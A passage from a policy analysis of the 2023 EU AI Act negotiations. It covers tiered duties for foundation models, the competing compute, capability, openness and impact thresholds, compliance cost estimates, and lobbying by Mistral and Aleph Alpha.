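The Commission could also audit the model to check whether the provider complied with the Act, taking into account the scientific panel's opinion, or to investigate safety risks after the panel had sent a "qualified report", a formal warning. It could do the audit itself or delegate it to independent auditors or vetted red-teamers, who could request access to the model through an API. This was a clear advance on the October paper, under which auditors could check only the transparency duties. Testers with API access can send a model thousands of hostile requests and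 record the answers, but they cannot inspect its training data or internal parameters. So they could discover that a model helps with a cyberattack, for example, but could not confirm that its provider had respected copyright.

High-impact models would also undergo adversarial evaluation, the scheme's term for red-teaming, by either the provider's own team or an outside one. For outside testing, the Commission could designate vetted red-teamers, who had to be expert, independent of model providers, diligent, accurate and objective. It would keep a register of them and set the selection procedure in delegated acts. In October the presidency had insisted on outside testers for the upper tier, and Google had objected that qualified ones were scarce. Allowing internal teams reduced the need for outside testers, but it also meant that a company could in principle have tested its own most powerful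 model, unless the Commission chose to send in outsiders.

If an audit revealed serious risks, the Commission could ask the provider to reduce them and bring the model into line with the Act. According to Akin, it could order compliance or impose sanctions once it had found a violation. Companies could be fined for breaching their duties or for refusing to cooperate with requests for documents, audits or corrective measures. The presidency planned to set fines as a percentage of a company's worldwide turnover but left the percentage open, so it was impossible to judge whether they would deter a company the size of Google.

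The Multiplatform.ai article also describes an emergency procedure that could lead to the withdrawal of AI systems from the market. It applied to systems that posed significant risks across the EU, in exceptional cases where the functioning of the internal market was in danger. In October the presidency had wanted the AI Office to be able to suspend a model as a last resort. None of the November accounts mentions such a power over models, although the term "corrective measures" might have covered it.

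### The scientific panel

The panel of independent experts was the main new body in the scheme. The October paper had allowed the AI Office to act if scientists warned of a risk, but it did not assign that task to any particular scientists. The panel would help develop methods for evaluating what foundation models can do, advise on the designation and emergence of high-impact models, and monitor possible safety risks. The AI Office would support the Commission alongside the panel, and the scheme provided for regular consultation of scientists, civil society and developers.

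The panel's advice on designation could have partly made up for the vague definition, since experts who follow the field can recognise an unusually capable model without a numerical threshold. Members had to have recognised expertise in AI and disclose conflicts of interest, but they could also apply to become vetted red-teamers. An expert could have helped to trigger an audit and then carried it out. That would have made good use of scarce knowledge but given the provider grounds to question the auditor's impartiality.

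The draft articles did not yet include many of the practical rules. The Commission was to adopt implementing acts setting out the AI Office's role, how the panel would be appointed and how audits would be conducted.

### The end of the third tier

The November draft seems to have dropped the October paper's separate duties for general-purpose AI systems used at scale. Taylor Wessing's summary of the draft contains no user threshold, outside testing or risk assessment for such systems. The duties it reports applied when a provider licensed a general-purpose system to a company that used it for high-risk purposes. The provider then had to specify the possible high-risk uses and give the company the information it needed to comply with the Act.

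General-purpose systems thus remained in the draft, as Publyon's description confirms, but the duties now applied to those licensed for a high-risk use instead of those with many users. Google (2023) had made a similar proposal in October, arguing that the Act should regulate such systems only in high-risk uses. The change removed most of the duplication between testing a model and testing the chatbot built on it. But a popular chatbot built on an ordinary model would no longer have faced outside testing, and a provider that offered it only to consumers might have had no duties under this provision.

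### A definition in place of a compute test

The November accounts do not mention the October paper's compute test. According to them, the Commission would choose both the measure and its value.

The presidency gained flexibility, because the Commission could have revised the criteria without reopening the law, using test results, the number of products built on a model or evidence from the scientific panel. Kutterer notes that smaller models trained on more and better data could already outperform larger ones, and expects any compute threshold to become less useful over time.

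The main drawback of the verbal test was its unpredictability. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but cannot know then whether a model will perform well above the average, because this depends on how the training turns out and what competitors release in the meantime. If high-impact models needed red-teaming before release, as Verfassungsblog reports, developers would have had to know whether their models qualified when the test was hardest to apply.

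No account of the November draft mentions the October paper's procedure for notifying the AI Office and contesting a classification. The panel was to advise on designations, so the Commission would probably have named the high-impact models itself. A company would have known from a formal decision whether its model faced the stricter duties, but until the Commission adopted its criteria, it was unclear whether any model would.

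## Competing tests for the upper tier

The presidency had separated the tiers by training compute in October and by comparison with the average model in November. Companies, research groups and the Parliament's negotiators proposed other tests, based on what went into a model, what it could do or how many people relied on it. The choice of test affected when a developer would learn that the heavier duties applied, which could be before training, after training or months after release.

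### The case for training compute

The presidency had chosen compute as a stand-in for capabilities that nobody could yet measure. Guillem Bas of the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a science-policy organisation, wrote the most detailed defence of this choice, *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI*. He cited research that had found a strong correlation between a model's training compute and its performance, and added that authorities could measure, verify and trace compute.

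A developer can calculate the figure in two ways. One is to multiply the operations in each pass through the network by the number of passes, which requires knowing the model's design. The other is to multiply the speed of the chips by the training time and by the share of their capacity used, typically 30% to 40%. For example, a company that ran 10,000 chips, each rated at 3 × 10^14 operations a second, for 100 days at 35% of capacity would perform about 9 × 10^24 operations. Auditors could check a company's claim against its budget, its training logs and the size of the model. They could also ask the cloud provider, since few companies own enough chips for such a run.

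The main practical advantage of a compute test is that developers know the figure early. The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023), a think tank's proposal for tiers that predates the Spanish drafts, noted that developers have it internally and can predict it, because compute is a major part of their costs. Bruegel's *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* similarly noted that computing needs and investment are known in advance, while downloads, revenues and use in other products become known only once a model has established itself. Under the October plan, a company could therefore have booked its outside testers while its model was still training.

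Bas (2023), in *RCG Position Paper*, suggested an initial threshold of 10^24 FLOP for the upper tier, which only seven models exceeded at the time. A threshold of 10^23 would have added about twenty more, including the open-source model BLOOM, whose makers probably could not have afforded to comply with the upper tier's duties. Bas wanted the Commission to set the threshold outside the Act so that it could be changed quickly.

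### Objections to compute

The European AI Forum and its co-signatories, including the German company Aleph Alpha, objected that compute had no link to risk, that the threshold would need constant updating, and that companies could easily get around it.

The statement's first point went too far in denying any correlation between compute and capabilities. Google, which also opposed the threshold, conceded that larger models were generally more capable at that time. The statement's technical grounds were also weak. It described FLOPS as a speed and associated training with CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, although developers train large models mainly on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once.

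The objection is stronger when it concerns only risk. A drug-discovery model may need little compute and still help someone design a poison, as Bas acknowledged. The US executive order of October 2023 addressed this by setting a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The Spanish texts had no lower threshold for such models, and a model that narrow might not have counted as a foundation model.

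In its *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, Google compared two models trained with the same compute. One developer checks its data for bias and tests the model continuously, while the other does neither. The first model is safer, but a compute threshold treats them alike. This is true, but it is a weak argument against using compute to decide which models need testing, because the upper tier was meant to make the second developer adopt the first's practices.

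Google's argument about efficiency was more damaging. It wrote that compute tracks capability only while model design, training method and data stay the same, and that developers constantly improve all three. It cited Mistral 7B, a small model from the French start-up Mistral AI that performed surprisingly well for its size. It also cited distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, so that the small model can gain abilities that took far more compute to produce. Its third example, a technique called LoRA, was less apt, because LoRA reduces the resources needed to adapt a finished model but not the compute used in the original training.

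The trend continued with later models. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, pointed out that Meta's Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, a model with more than twenty times as many parameters. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP, against an estimated 2.8 × 10^24 for Falcon. The gap in compute was therefore much smaller than the gap in parameters, but a roughly fourfold difference is still enough to move a model across a threshold.

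This is also why the threshold would have needed regular updating. Bas cited estimates that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of language performance every 5 to 13 months. Training GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. At those rates, a developer could match its performance two years later with between 7.5 × 10^23 and 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

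Whether that would be a failure depends on what the upper tier was for. If GPT-4's abilities were dangerous in themselves, the threshold should fall as those abilities require less compute. If the danger came from abilities that nobody yet understood, as the October definition implied, the threshold should rise with the compute used to train the leading models. Bas described both pressures. The presidency planned to adjust the threshold but did not say which pressure it should follow. Although sympathetic to the method, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) concluded that regulators should update such thresholds and combine them with other metrics.

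The European AI Forum did not explain how companies would evade the threshold. Hooker later argued that laws that don't specify how to count FLOP leave many loopholes. For instance, a developer might train a model in several stages and report only the last. The negotiators seem to have noticed this problem. The presidency's text of 28 November referred to "the amount of compute", and the *GPAI Compromise proposal* of 6 December to "the cumulative amount".

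### Open and closed models

The European AI Forum and its partners proposed using openness instead of compute as the test for the upper tier. Every provider would have to document its model and test it internally. A provider that also published the model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have no further duties. All other providers would face nearly all the upper-tier duties in the October paper.

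The reasoning was that nobody could yet say how to evaluate foundation models, mainly because developers disclosed so little about them. Publication would let outsiders study the models, and companies that refused to publish would have to accept official scrutiny instead.

However, the test fails to identify the most powerful models. It would have placed a start-up in the upper tier for keeping a modest model private to protect its business, but excluded a company that published the world's most capable model. Bas argued for the opposite treatment of powerful open models, because their developers lose control over them on release and so have more reason to test thoroughly beforehand. The proposal also let providers withhold business secrets and still count as open. Since those secrets often include training data, a company might have qualified without publishing the information that outsiders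 needed most.

### The rapporteurs' four criteria

The Parliament's two rapporteurs, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, sent their criteria to their colleagues on 8 November, three days after the presidency's draft. DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update* (2023) lists four: the amount of training data, the number of parameters, the training compute and the model's performance on benchmarks that still had to be developed. The rapporteurs drew up the list because the Parliament had demanded that the Act itself contain the criteria.

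Three of the four criteria (training compute, parameters and training data) are closely related, so using them together makes evasion less difficult than it might appear. Anyone who knows two of these figures for a language model can roughly work out the third. The extra figures do show how a developer divided its compute between model size and data. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens takes the same compute as one with 7 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion. If a model had to pass every threshold, a developer could stay out of the upper tier by keeping one figure low. If one threshold were enough, a small model trained on a great deal of text could qualify on data alone.

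In October, the presidency had also considered using the amount of training data as a metric. According to the Council of the EU's note of 17 October, one reason was that some research suggested this amount would not change much in the coming years. But Meta used 2 trillion tokens for Llama 2 in July 2023 and more than seven times as many for Llama 3 in April 2024, so a data threshold would also have needed updating.

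Only the fourth criterion concerned what a model could do, and nobody could yet apply it. The other three were kept for a different purpose. *Annex XIII* of the EU AI Act lists parameters, data and compute among the factors that the Commission must weigh when it designates a model individually.

### Measured capability

Google wrote that if the Act had to have an upper tier, evaluations of a model's outputs should decide which models belonged in it. The rapporteurs had put this test last. Google wanted the evaluations to look for "materially new capabilities" that could bring new safety risks compared with existing models, and likened this to crash-testing a car instead of inspecting how the factory built it. Under its proposal, the Act would state the aim, and voluntary codes would supply the tests and thresholds.

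In principle, the capability test was the best of the tests because it measured capability directly, while compute only approximates it. It would have included a small model with unusual abilities and excluded a large but mediocre one. The benchmark tests in the October plan would have produced some of the results needed to apply it.

Google conceded that performance evaluations were "not commonly established or defined" and called the field very nascent. It also acknowledged that capability is not the same as risk, because a weak model can do harm in a sensitive setting or once someone has removed its safety filters. Until experts agreed on the tests, the upper tier would have been empty or the companies, including Google, would have had to decide for themselves who belonged in it.

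The crash test comparison also supports the other side's case. Regulators do not wait for a poor result before requiring a crash test, and they would not let a manufacturer design the test alone. Google considered it an advantage that benchmarks take safety measures into account. But under such a test, a developer could have left the upper tier by adding filters, even if the model's underlying abilities were unchanged and users could bypass the filters.

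Bas advised the negotiators not to adopt existing benchmarks yet, because results were hard to compare, models soon reached the top of the scale, and a developer could train a model to do badly on a particular test. Mozilla's *The AI Act and Foundation Models Considerations for Trilogue* added that model developers often created the benchmarks themselves. It recommended that the AI Office consult evaluation experts with no current ties to the industry. Bas recommended that the law at least allow the regulator to use benchmarks later, which was close to the presidency's October plan to start with compute and move on to better measures.

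### Demonstrated impact

On 1 December, five days before the final trilogue was due to begin, Stanford CRFM published a proposal for two tiers based on a model's demonstrated effect on society. Its researchers argued that impact is the main reason for governments to scrutinise anything, and that legislators should be cautious given the uncertainty about foundation models. They cited the Digital Services Act as a precedent. They presented the plan as a possible compromise between the negotiators, not as their ideal law.

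They listed seven measures that could stand in for impact, with different ways of obtaining them:

| Measure | How the authorities could obtain it |
|---|---|
| Paying customers | From the provider, which should know the number |
| High-risk systems built on the model, their total users, and the number of high-risk areas they cover | From the EU database, if companies named the underlying model when registering a high-risk system |
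| All applications built on the model, their total users, and the number of queries to the model | From providers and distributors working together, or through market surveillance |

In October, the presidency had already suggested that some products declare their underlying model. Stanford CRFM wanted to extend these declarations to other products, especially to help track the use of open models. It compared this with counting a scientific paper's citations, which is possible even though its authors cannot see who reads it.

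The researchers' proposal, like Google's, depended on information that nobody had yet collected. Developers disclosed too little about how their models were used, so the researchers did not propose a threshold. They wanted the AI Office to set one and to be able to change it quickly. If no good measure of impact existed by 2025 or 2026, the law could allow measures such as compute as a fallback.

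The main weakness of the test based on user numbers was timing. A new model has no users on the day of its release, so the provider would not have had to admit outside auditors or report red-teaming results to the AI Office until the model was already widely used. That delay may be acceptable for harms that grow with use, such as bias in recruitment software, but it is much less acceptable for a model that could help one person carry out a cyberattack. Google had argued in October that malicious users seek out harmful capabilities whether or not a system is popular. It also asked how anyone would count the users of a model that many companies had built into their products.

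Adoption can also grow faster than regulators can measure it. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Spring*, ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after its launch. An authority that collected figures once a year could have missed that entire rise.

Impact did have one clear advantage for small developers. A company that spent heavily on training but found few customers would have stayed in the baseline tier, whereas a compute test would have put it in the upper tier before it had sold anything. In the Council of the EU's note of 28 November, the presidency proposed using both tests, with entry to the upper tier through either a threshold of 10^26 FLOP or 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The final Act made compute the default, but Bommasani, Hau and colleagues (2024) note in *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* that it keeps the number of users as an alternative criterion.

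### Three models under each test

GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, all available in autumn 2023, show how much the tests' results differ. The compute figure for GPT-4 is an estimate by the research group Epoch, which Bas cites. The benchmark scores are the developers' published results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

| | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP (estimated) | 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP (calculated from disclosed figures) | Not disclosed |
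| Parameters | Not disclosed | 70 billion (disclosed) | About 7 billion (disclosed) |
| Training tokens | Not disclosed | 2 trillion (disclosed) | Not disclosed |
| MMLU score | 86.4% (disclosed) | 68.9% (disclosed) | 60.1% (disclosed) |
| Can others download the model? | No | Yes | Yes |

With a training-compute threshold of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP, only GPT-4 is in the upper tier, although Llama 2 70B misses the lower threshold by only 16%. At 10^26, the presidency's figure of 28 November, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B are all below the threshold. Mistral AI has not disclosed its compute, but a model with 7 billion parameters would need about 24 trillion tokens to reach 10^24 FLOP, twelve times as many as Meta used for Llama 2. At 10^23 FLOP, Llama 2 70B would also be in the upper tier, as would Mistral 7B if Mistral AI trained it on more than about 2.4 trillion tokens.

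**The rapporteurs' criteria.** An outsider could not apply the full list to GPT-4, because OpenAI has disclosed neither its parameter count nor its training data. The AI Office would have had to demand this information. The order of Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B is also uncertain, because Llama 2 70B has ten times as many parameters but Mistral AI may have used more training data.

On capability, as measured by MMLU, GPT-4 comes first by a wide margin. The other two models are less than nine points apart, closer than their sizes suggest, which supports Google's view that parameters are a poor guide to performance. A cut-off of 80% would select only GPT-4, and one of 65% would add Llama 2 70B. Neither cut-off has an established connection with danger, because MMLU tests knowledge and reasoning and does not measure whether a model will help with an attack.

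An openness test would have put GPT-4 in the upper tier because the model is closed. Meta published Llama 2 with a research paper and a guide to responsible use, which might have been enough for the baseline tier. Mistral AI let anyone download its model but did not describe the training data. Its model, the smallest of the three, would have faced the same outside testing as GPT-4 unless Mistral could have relied on the exception for business secrets.

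Under the impact test, GPT-4 would not have qualified for the upper tier on the day of its release. It would probably have qualified soon afterwards, because Morgan Stanley, Khan Academy, Duolingo and Stripe were using it in products and services within weeks, according to Stanford CRFM's *Ecosystem Graphs* (2023). For the two downloadable models, the result would have depended on which of Stanford's measures the AI Office chose. Counting paying customers would have missed the companies that ran the models for free on their own computers. Either model might have reached the upper tier if the AI Office had counted applications instead, but such a count may not have been possible.

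## Proportionality and small companies: Mistral and Aleph Alpha

Supporters of the Spanish proposals called the tiers proportionate because the heaviest duties would fall on the companies best able to afford them. Smaller developers would mostly have to document their models. Yet some of the loudest opposition came from two smaller developers, Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. Both trained their own large language models with far less money than OpenAI or Google. They also had easy access to the French and German governments, which turned against the scheme in November 2023.

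### The case for tiers

That month, researchers and civil society organisations published an open letter supporting the presidency's approach. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, who quotes the letter at length, writes in *Give me compromise, or give me chaos* that the signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, also signed. Its *Major researchers, think tanks, CSOs support Spanish foundation models risk management approach* reproduces a passage in which the signatories presented the Spanish proposal as a refinement of the Parliament's position.

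The case for tiers combined four claims:

- Compliance costs weigh more heavily on small developers than on large ones.
- The gravest risks come from the most powerful models.
- Duties on large developers relieve the many small firms that build on their models.
- The upper tier would at first include few companies, and hardly any European ones.

Bruegel had warned that applying every duty in full to every developer would strengthen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which already had a considerable lead. It added that a small firm with few customers could do less damage. Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, argued that tiers would allow competitors to emerge "without onerous restrictions". In *Why Europe Must Not Let AI Firms Put Profits Before People* (2023), she also wanted developers to prevent mass misinformation, bioterrorism and large cyberattacks before releasing a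 model. The signatories of the open letter stressed that few companies could afford to train high-impact models. They expected the strict duties to cover fewer than 20 companies worldwide, each capitalised at more than $100 million, while the EU had thousands of potential users.

### Why the two companies objected

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, opposed regulating models at all, which would rule out even the lightest baseline tier. In a statement quoted by Willison (2023), he compared models to the programming language C, since governments ban malware written in C but not C itself. He had told a conference in October that application developers were responsible for making their applications safe, according to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023).

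The comparison is flawed because a model, unlike a programming language, is trained on data and produces text itself, and it can reproduce biases that its customers cannot see or remove. In a separate letter to the German government, which Marcus also signed, researchers argued that only a model's provider knows its training data, safeguards and likely weaknesses.

Aleph Alpha's objections were more practical. In the statement it signed with the European AI Forum, it warned that the extra requirements would raise companies' costs and delay their entry to the market. Vague duties are especially hard for a small company, which may have no legal department to interpret them.

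Both companies also wanted to compete with OpenAI, and success might have taken their future models into the upper tier. The November draft left the criteria to be set later, so Mistral could not have known whether a model it was planning would qualify. The Mozilla Foundation supported tiers but recognised that the upper one could affect "start-up challengers". It suggested letting a small company or research non-profit that released an advanced open-source model apply for a waiver from some duties. The waiver would have suited Mistral, which let anyone download its first model, better than Aleph Alpha, which kept its models closed.

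The German AI Association (2023), which represents more than 400 small companies and start-ups, feared that prohibitive costs or forced disclosure of trade secrets would disadvantage European developers against foreign ones. The same rules would have applied to American companies selling in the EU, so any disadvantage would have come from size. OpenAI could spread the cost of a compliance team over far more customers than a small company could. Disclosure could also hurt a newcomer more if its training methods were its main advantage over richer rivals.

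### Lobbying in Paris, Berlin and Brussels

Mistral lobbied through Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs and an ally of President Macron. The Innovator describes him as a co-founding adviser of the company. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, reports that Mistral opened a lobbying office in Brussels in the summer of 2023 and put him in charge of EU relations.

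O was also one of three initiators of the executives' letter of June 2023 (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2024). Fortune (2023) quotes its warning that innovative companies might move abroad and investors might withdraw from European foundation models. O went further and said the Parliament's approach "de facto prohibits" European large language models, according to AI Business' *France*. As a minister in 2022, he had called for more regulation, even if Europe ended up with different rules from the United States. The Innovator reports that by late 2023 he and his allies wanted a voluntary code to replace the binding duties on model providers.

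Mistral's representatives met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, little more than two months after the company was founded. The founders of Mistral and Dust, another French start-up, dined with Macron. Stanislas Polu of Dust wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and heard the state announce it the next. Corporate Europe Observatory treats this as a sign of influence on the French position, but Polu does not mention the AI Act in the quoted remark.

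O's role drew criticism. The group reports that the French authority for transparency in public life had barred him from lobbying his former colleagues in government, and that French senators had objected to a conflict of interest. *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023) reports that Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, publicly told O that former officeholders should stay out of politics related to their old portfolio. Kaljulaid notes that the EU commissioner Thierry Breton accused Mistral and other AI companies of self-serving lobbying.

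Aleph Alpha, whose investors included SAP and Bosch, had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, between June and November 2023. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, met the whole cabinet at a government retreat in August. In lobbying papers obtained by the German group LobbyControl, the company insisted that the law should regulate only applications, not models. That position is hard to reconcile with the statement it signed in October, which accepted some duties for every model. The company may have offered those duties as a fallback if rules for models proved unavoidable.

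Mistral had presented itself as a European alternative to the American companies, but in February 2024 it announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the two companies had already been discussing the deal during the negotiations on the Act. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, he reported that people involved in the Act had noticed the largest companies lobbying less towards the end, when Mistral was making the case for them. This does not prove coordination, because Microsoft and Google had less need to lobby if a French start-up was already asking for what they wanted.

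### What compliance would have cost

Stanford CRFM challenged the developers who complained about costs to say which duties were especially onerous. In its two-tier proposal, CRFM called for all foundation model providers to publish a transparency report and gave its own judgement of what each item would cost. The items came largely from the Parliament's text, so they correspond only roughly to the Spanish baseline.

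The researchers expected 13 items to involve "minimal cost", including the computing power used, the results of evaluations and the permitted uses. Developers already needed most of this information to run their businesses. Three items would involve "some cost": the sources of the training data, a summary of the data, and the foreseeable risks along with the measures taken against them. The cost of registering a model would depend on the form.

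These ratings left out legal staff, an omission that matters most for the training data. The researchers acknowledged that disclosing data sources might require legal review because it could expose a developer to liability. The German AI Association reported that members that developed models were particularly concerned about copyright provisions. Stanford's ratings therefore suggest that the information would cost little to collect, but they do not show that publishing it would be cheap or legally safe. The researchers could not confidently estimate the cost of the upper tier, but they expected it to be small compared with the cost of building a high-impact model.

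The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the Parliament's Article 28b, the most demanding text under negotiation. It added the costs of internal evaluations, external evaluations, and documentation with a quality management system, then compared the total with the investment needed to build a model, including the purchase of chips. The compliance costs given below are these totals.

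| Training compute | Investment per model | Compliance cost | Compliance as a share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €61 million | About €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €234 million | About €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP (GPT-4) | €457 million | About €1.0 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1,993 million | About €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The Future Society called these costs negligible and recommended stricter duties for models of 10^24 FLOP than those then under discussion. It had proposed its own tiers in September, so it was not a neutral observer, and it described its figures as preliminary. But many of its assumptions were cautious. It used San Francisco salaries, which it put at two to three times the European level, and allowed for repeating failed evaluations.

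The figures support the claim that compliance is a greater burden for small developers. When compute increases a hundredfold, the investment grows more than thirtyfold, but the cost of compliance rises by about 70%. Documentation and quality management cost the same €360,000 at every size.

The study is less helpful on companies as small as Mistral, because it assumes a wage bill of €41 million even for its smallest model, based on half of OpenAI's staff costs in 2022. Mistral had 22 employees when it was lobbying against the rules, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. If a company of that size paid each employee €200,000 a year and trained a model with 10^23 FLOP, a plausible amount for 7 billion parameters, it would invest about €6.3 million, assuming that hardware and energy costs shrink in proportion to compute. Article 28b would cost it about €730,000, or 12% of that investment,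 if internal evaluations also took a quarter less time than at 10^24 FLOP.

The Spanish baseline would have been cheaper. No account of it mentions compulsory outside evaluation or a quality management system, which makes up about €330,000 of the fixed cost. Without these, the cost falls to about €300,000, or 5%. Most of that pays for five people to spend more than two months on evaluations, which could still be a considerable burden on a company with 22 employees. These figures do not support O's claim that the Parliament's rules amounted to a prohibition, but a cost of 5% or 12% is not negligible.

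### Harm from smaller models

The open letter's signatories described a foundation model as a possible "single point of failure" for thousands of applications. This risk depends on both how many companies use the model and how powerful it is. CCIA, a trade body that represents some of the largest American technology companies, argued on its blog that a small or less capable model could do at least as much harm as a larger one, and that rules should depend on risk alone. The companies it represents had an interest in not being singled out.

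Mistral 7B is a good test of the argument. It had no moderation mechanism, as the company said when it released the model for download. Such a model can produce biased assessments of job applicants or large amounts of disinformation.

The claim that the most powerful models pose the gravest risks was reasonable for extreme misuse but much weaker for everyday harms. Helping someone plan a sophisticated cyberattack or develop a biological weapon takes more capability, and in 2023 the largest models were the most capable. Bruegel concluded that even small developers should identify risks, test their models and document them, though less rigorously than large ones. The October options paper required less of small developers, since its baseline did not include a duty to reduce the risks found.

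### Small firms that build models and small firms that use them

Far more small companies use foundation models than build them. In 2022 the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a network of 45,000 small and medium-sized technology companies, pointed out that most could not afford to train such models and used those of a few large providers. In *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators*, it therefore asked for balanced duties along the value chain.

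If OpenAI tests GPT-4 and documents its weaknesses, a small company that builds recruitment software on the model can focus on testing what it has added. Otherwise the company may be liable for faults it cannot fix. Kaljulaid wanted "the broadest shoulders" to bear the biggest load. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* argued that putting the burden on application developers gives model providers no incentive to design adequate safety controls.

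The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2023) estimated that compliance would cost a company of 50 people with a single AI product more than €300,000. It used this figure to argue for lighter rules, and supported governments that wanted to limit the duties on foundation models to transparency. But the figure is for a company that sells a product, so fewer duties for OpenAI would not have reduced it, and might have increased it by leaving more of the testing to the smaller company.

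Kaljulaid cited the DIGITAL SME Alliance as a supporter of regulating foundation models, but the alliance's position was narrower. Its president, Oliver Grün, wanted rules for models only "if they dominate the market". The alliance's *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation* asked for independent assessment of very large models, to be identified by computing power, end users and business users. It welcomed deregulation for start-ups and medium-sized companies that developed their own models.

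The German AI Association, whose members included both model developers and users, wanted nearly the reverse. It opposed a separate tier for "systemic risk" but supported a clear list of minimum duties towards the companies that build on a model. It warned that European developers with poor documentation could lose customers to richer providers that could offer to cover those customers' legal liability.

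Tiers could not resolve this conflict. Lighter duties would have saved Mistral money, but a small firm building on its model would have received less help than one building on GPT-4. The upper tier protected the customers of the largest developers, while customers of European developers relied on the baseline, which Mistral and Aleph Alpha wanted to weaken or abolish. Verfassungsblog similarly complained that the self-regulation favoured by France, Germany and Italy would shift costs onto thousands of users. However, it counted Mistral and Aleph Alpha among "BigTech", a poor description of a company with 22 employees.

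### European developers and the upper tier

In December 2023, The Future Society counted six private companies with models trained with at least 10^24 FLOP, five of them American (Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI) and one Chinese (Baidu). Only OpenAI, and possibly Inflection, had passed 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the December agreement. The prediction that the upper tier would at first cover mainly non-European companies was therefore correct at either threshold.

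For a time, Mistral and Aleph Alpha would thus have had lighter duties than their main American competitors. The Centre for Future Generations' *Europe's imperative to shape a safe AI future* argued that tiers would level the playing field for European companies. Both companies soon accepted the final rules. Mistral's Mensch called the Act "perfectly manageable" and Aleph Alpha's Andrulis said it was "fine", according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Andrulis credited late improvements to the text, so his remark does not show that he would have accepted the November draft.

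Mistral's advantage did not last long. In July 2024 it released Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters. By the usual rule of thumb, a model of that size passes 10^25 FLOP if it is trained on more than about 13.6 trillion tokens. Mistral has not disclosed how many it used, but Meta had used about 15 trillion for a much smaller model that spring. The research group Epoch also places Mistral Large 2 above the threshold. Mistral had therefore probably reached the level of the upper tier within eight months of the December agreement, and more than a year before the duties for models began to apply in August 2025. When it opposed the tiers, the company had good reason to consider its future models as well as its first.

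Aleph Alpha, by contrast, moved away from competing on large language models in 2024 and concentrated on helping companies and governments use AI. Fortune (2025) reported that by January 2025 well-financed start-ups in Germany and the UK had faltered or stopped making major models, leaving Mistral as Europe's only plausible competitor to OpenAI and Google. The Act's duties for models cannot have driven them out directly, because none yet applied, but the prospect of regulation may have discouraged some investors.

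In March 2025 Mensch, too, saw bigger problems than the Act, including the fragmented European market, and called the Act premature but "in a workable state" (Bertuzzi, 2025). Four months later Mistral nevertheless joined Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML in asking for a two-year pause before key duties took effect (MLex, *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act*, 2025).

The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets small and medium-sized companies in the upper tier comply in simpler ways, for example with less detailed reports on their models. Both Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed it. These simpler options may help few companies, because The Future Society estimates that a model at the threshold requires an investment of €234 million, and a company that can raise that much is unlikely to stay small.

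The amendments to the Act that entered into force in July 2026 do more for companies that build products on models than for those that train them. They postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission also proposed extending existing relief for small companies to firms with up to 749 employees, mainly by simplifying the paperwork for high-risk systems and limiting fines.

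## The objection of France, Germany and Italy, and the rewrites that followed

The presidency circulated its draft articles on 5 November 2023. France and Germany, with support from Italy, rejected binding rules for foundation models, and by 10 November the presidency could no longer negotiate on the draft. The Commission and then the presidency rewrote the tiers to regain the three governments' support without losing the Parliament's.

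### The meetings of 9 and 10 November

The objections surfaced on Thursday 9 November in the Council's working party on telecommunications. According to Kohn and van Neerven, some governments opposed any plans to regulate foundation models there. The next day, the Parliament's negotiators left a meeting with the Council early, as Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, told IAPP. Silicon UK describes this as a protest walkout.

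Zenner said that as he left the room he would have given the Act a 0% or 10% chance, but by the following Wednesday he put it at 50%. The presidency had meanwhile offered to reconsider its rules for foundation models and was talking directly to the governments that opposed them. The presidency had less than four weeks until the last planned trilogue to find a text acceptable both to governments that wanted no binding rules and to a Parliament that insisted on them.

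### A "regulation in the regulation"

Kohn and van Neerven report that critics called the tiers a "regulation within regulation". The Act would have classified AI systems by their use and, separately, models by their power, with different duties and supervisors for each. A company that trained a model and sold recruitment software built on it would have answered to the Commission for the model and to a national authority for the software.

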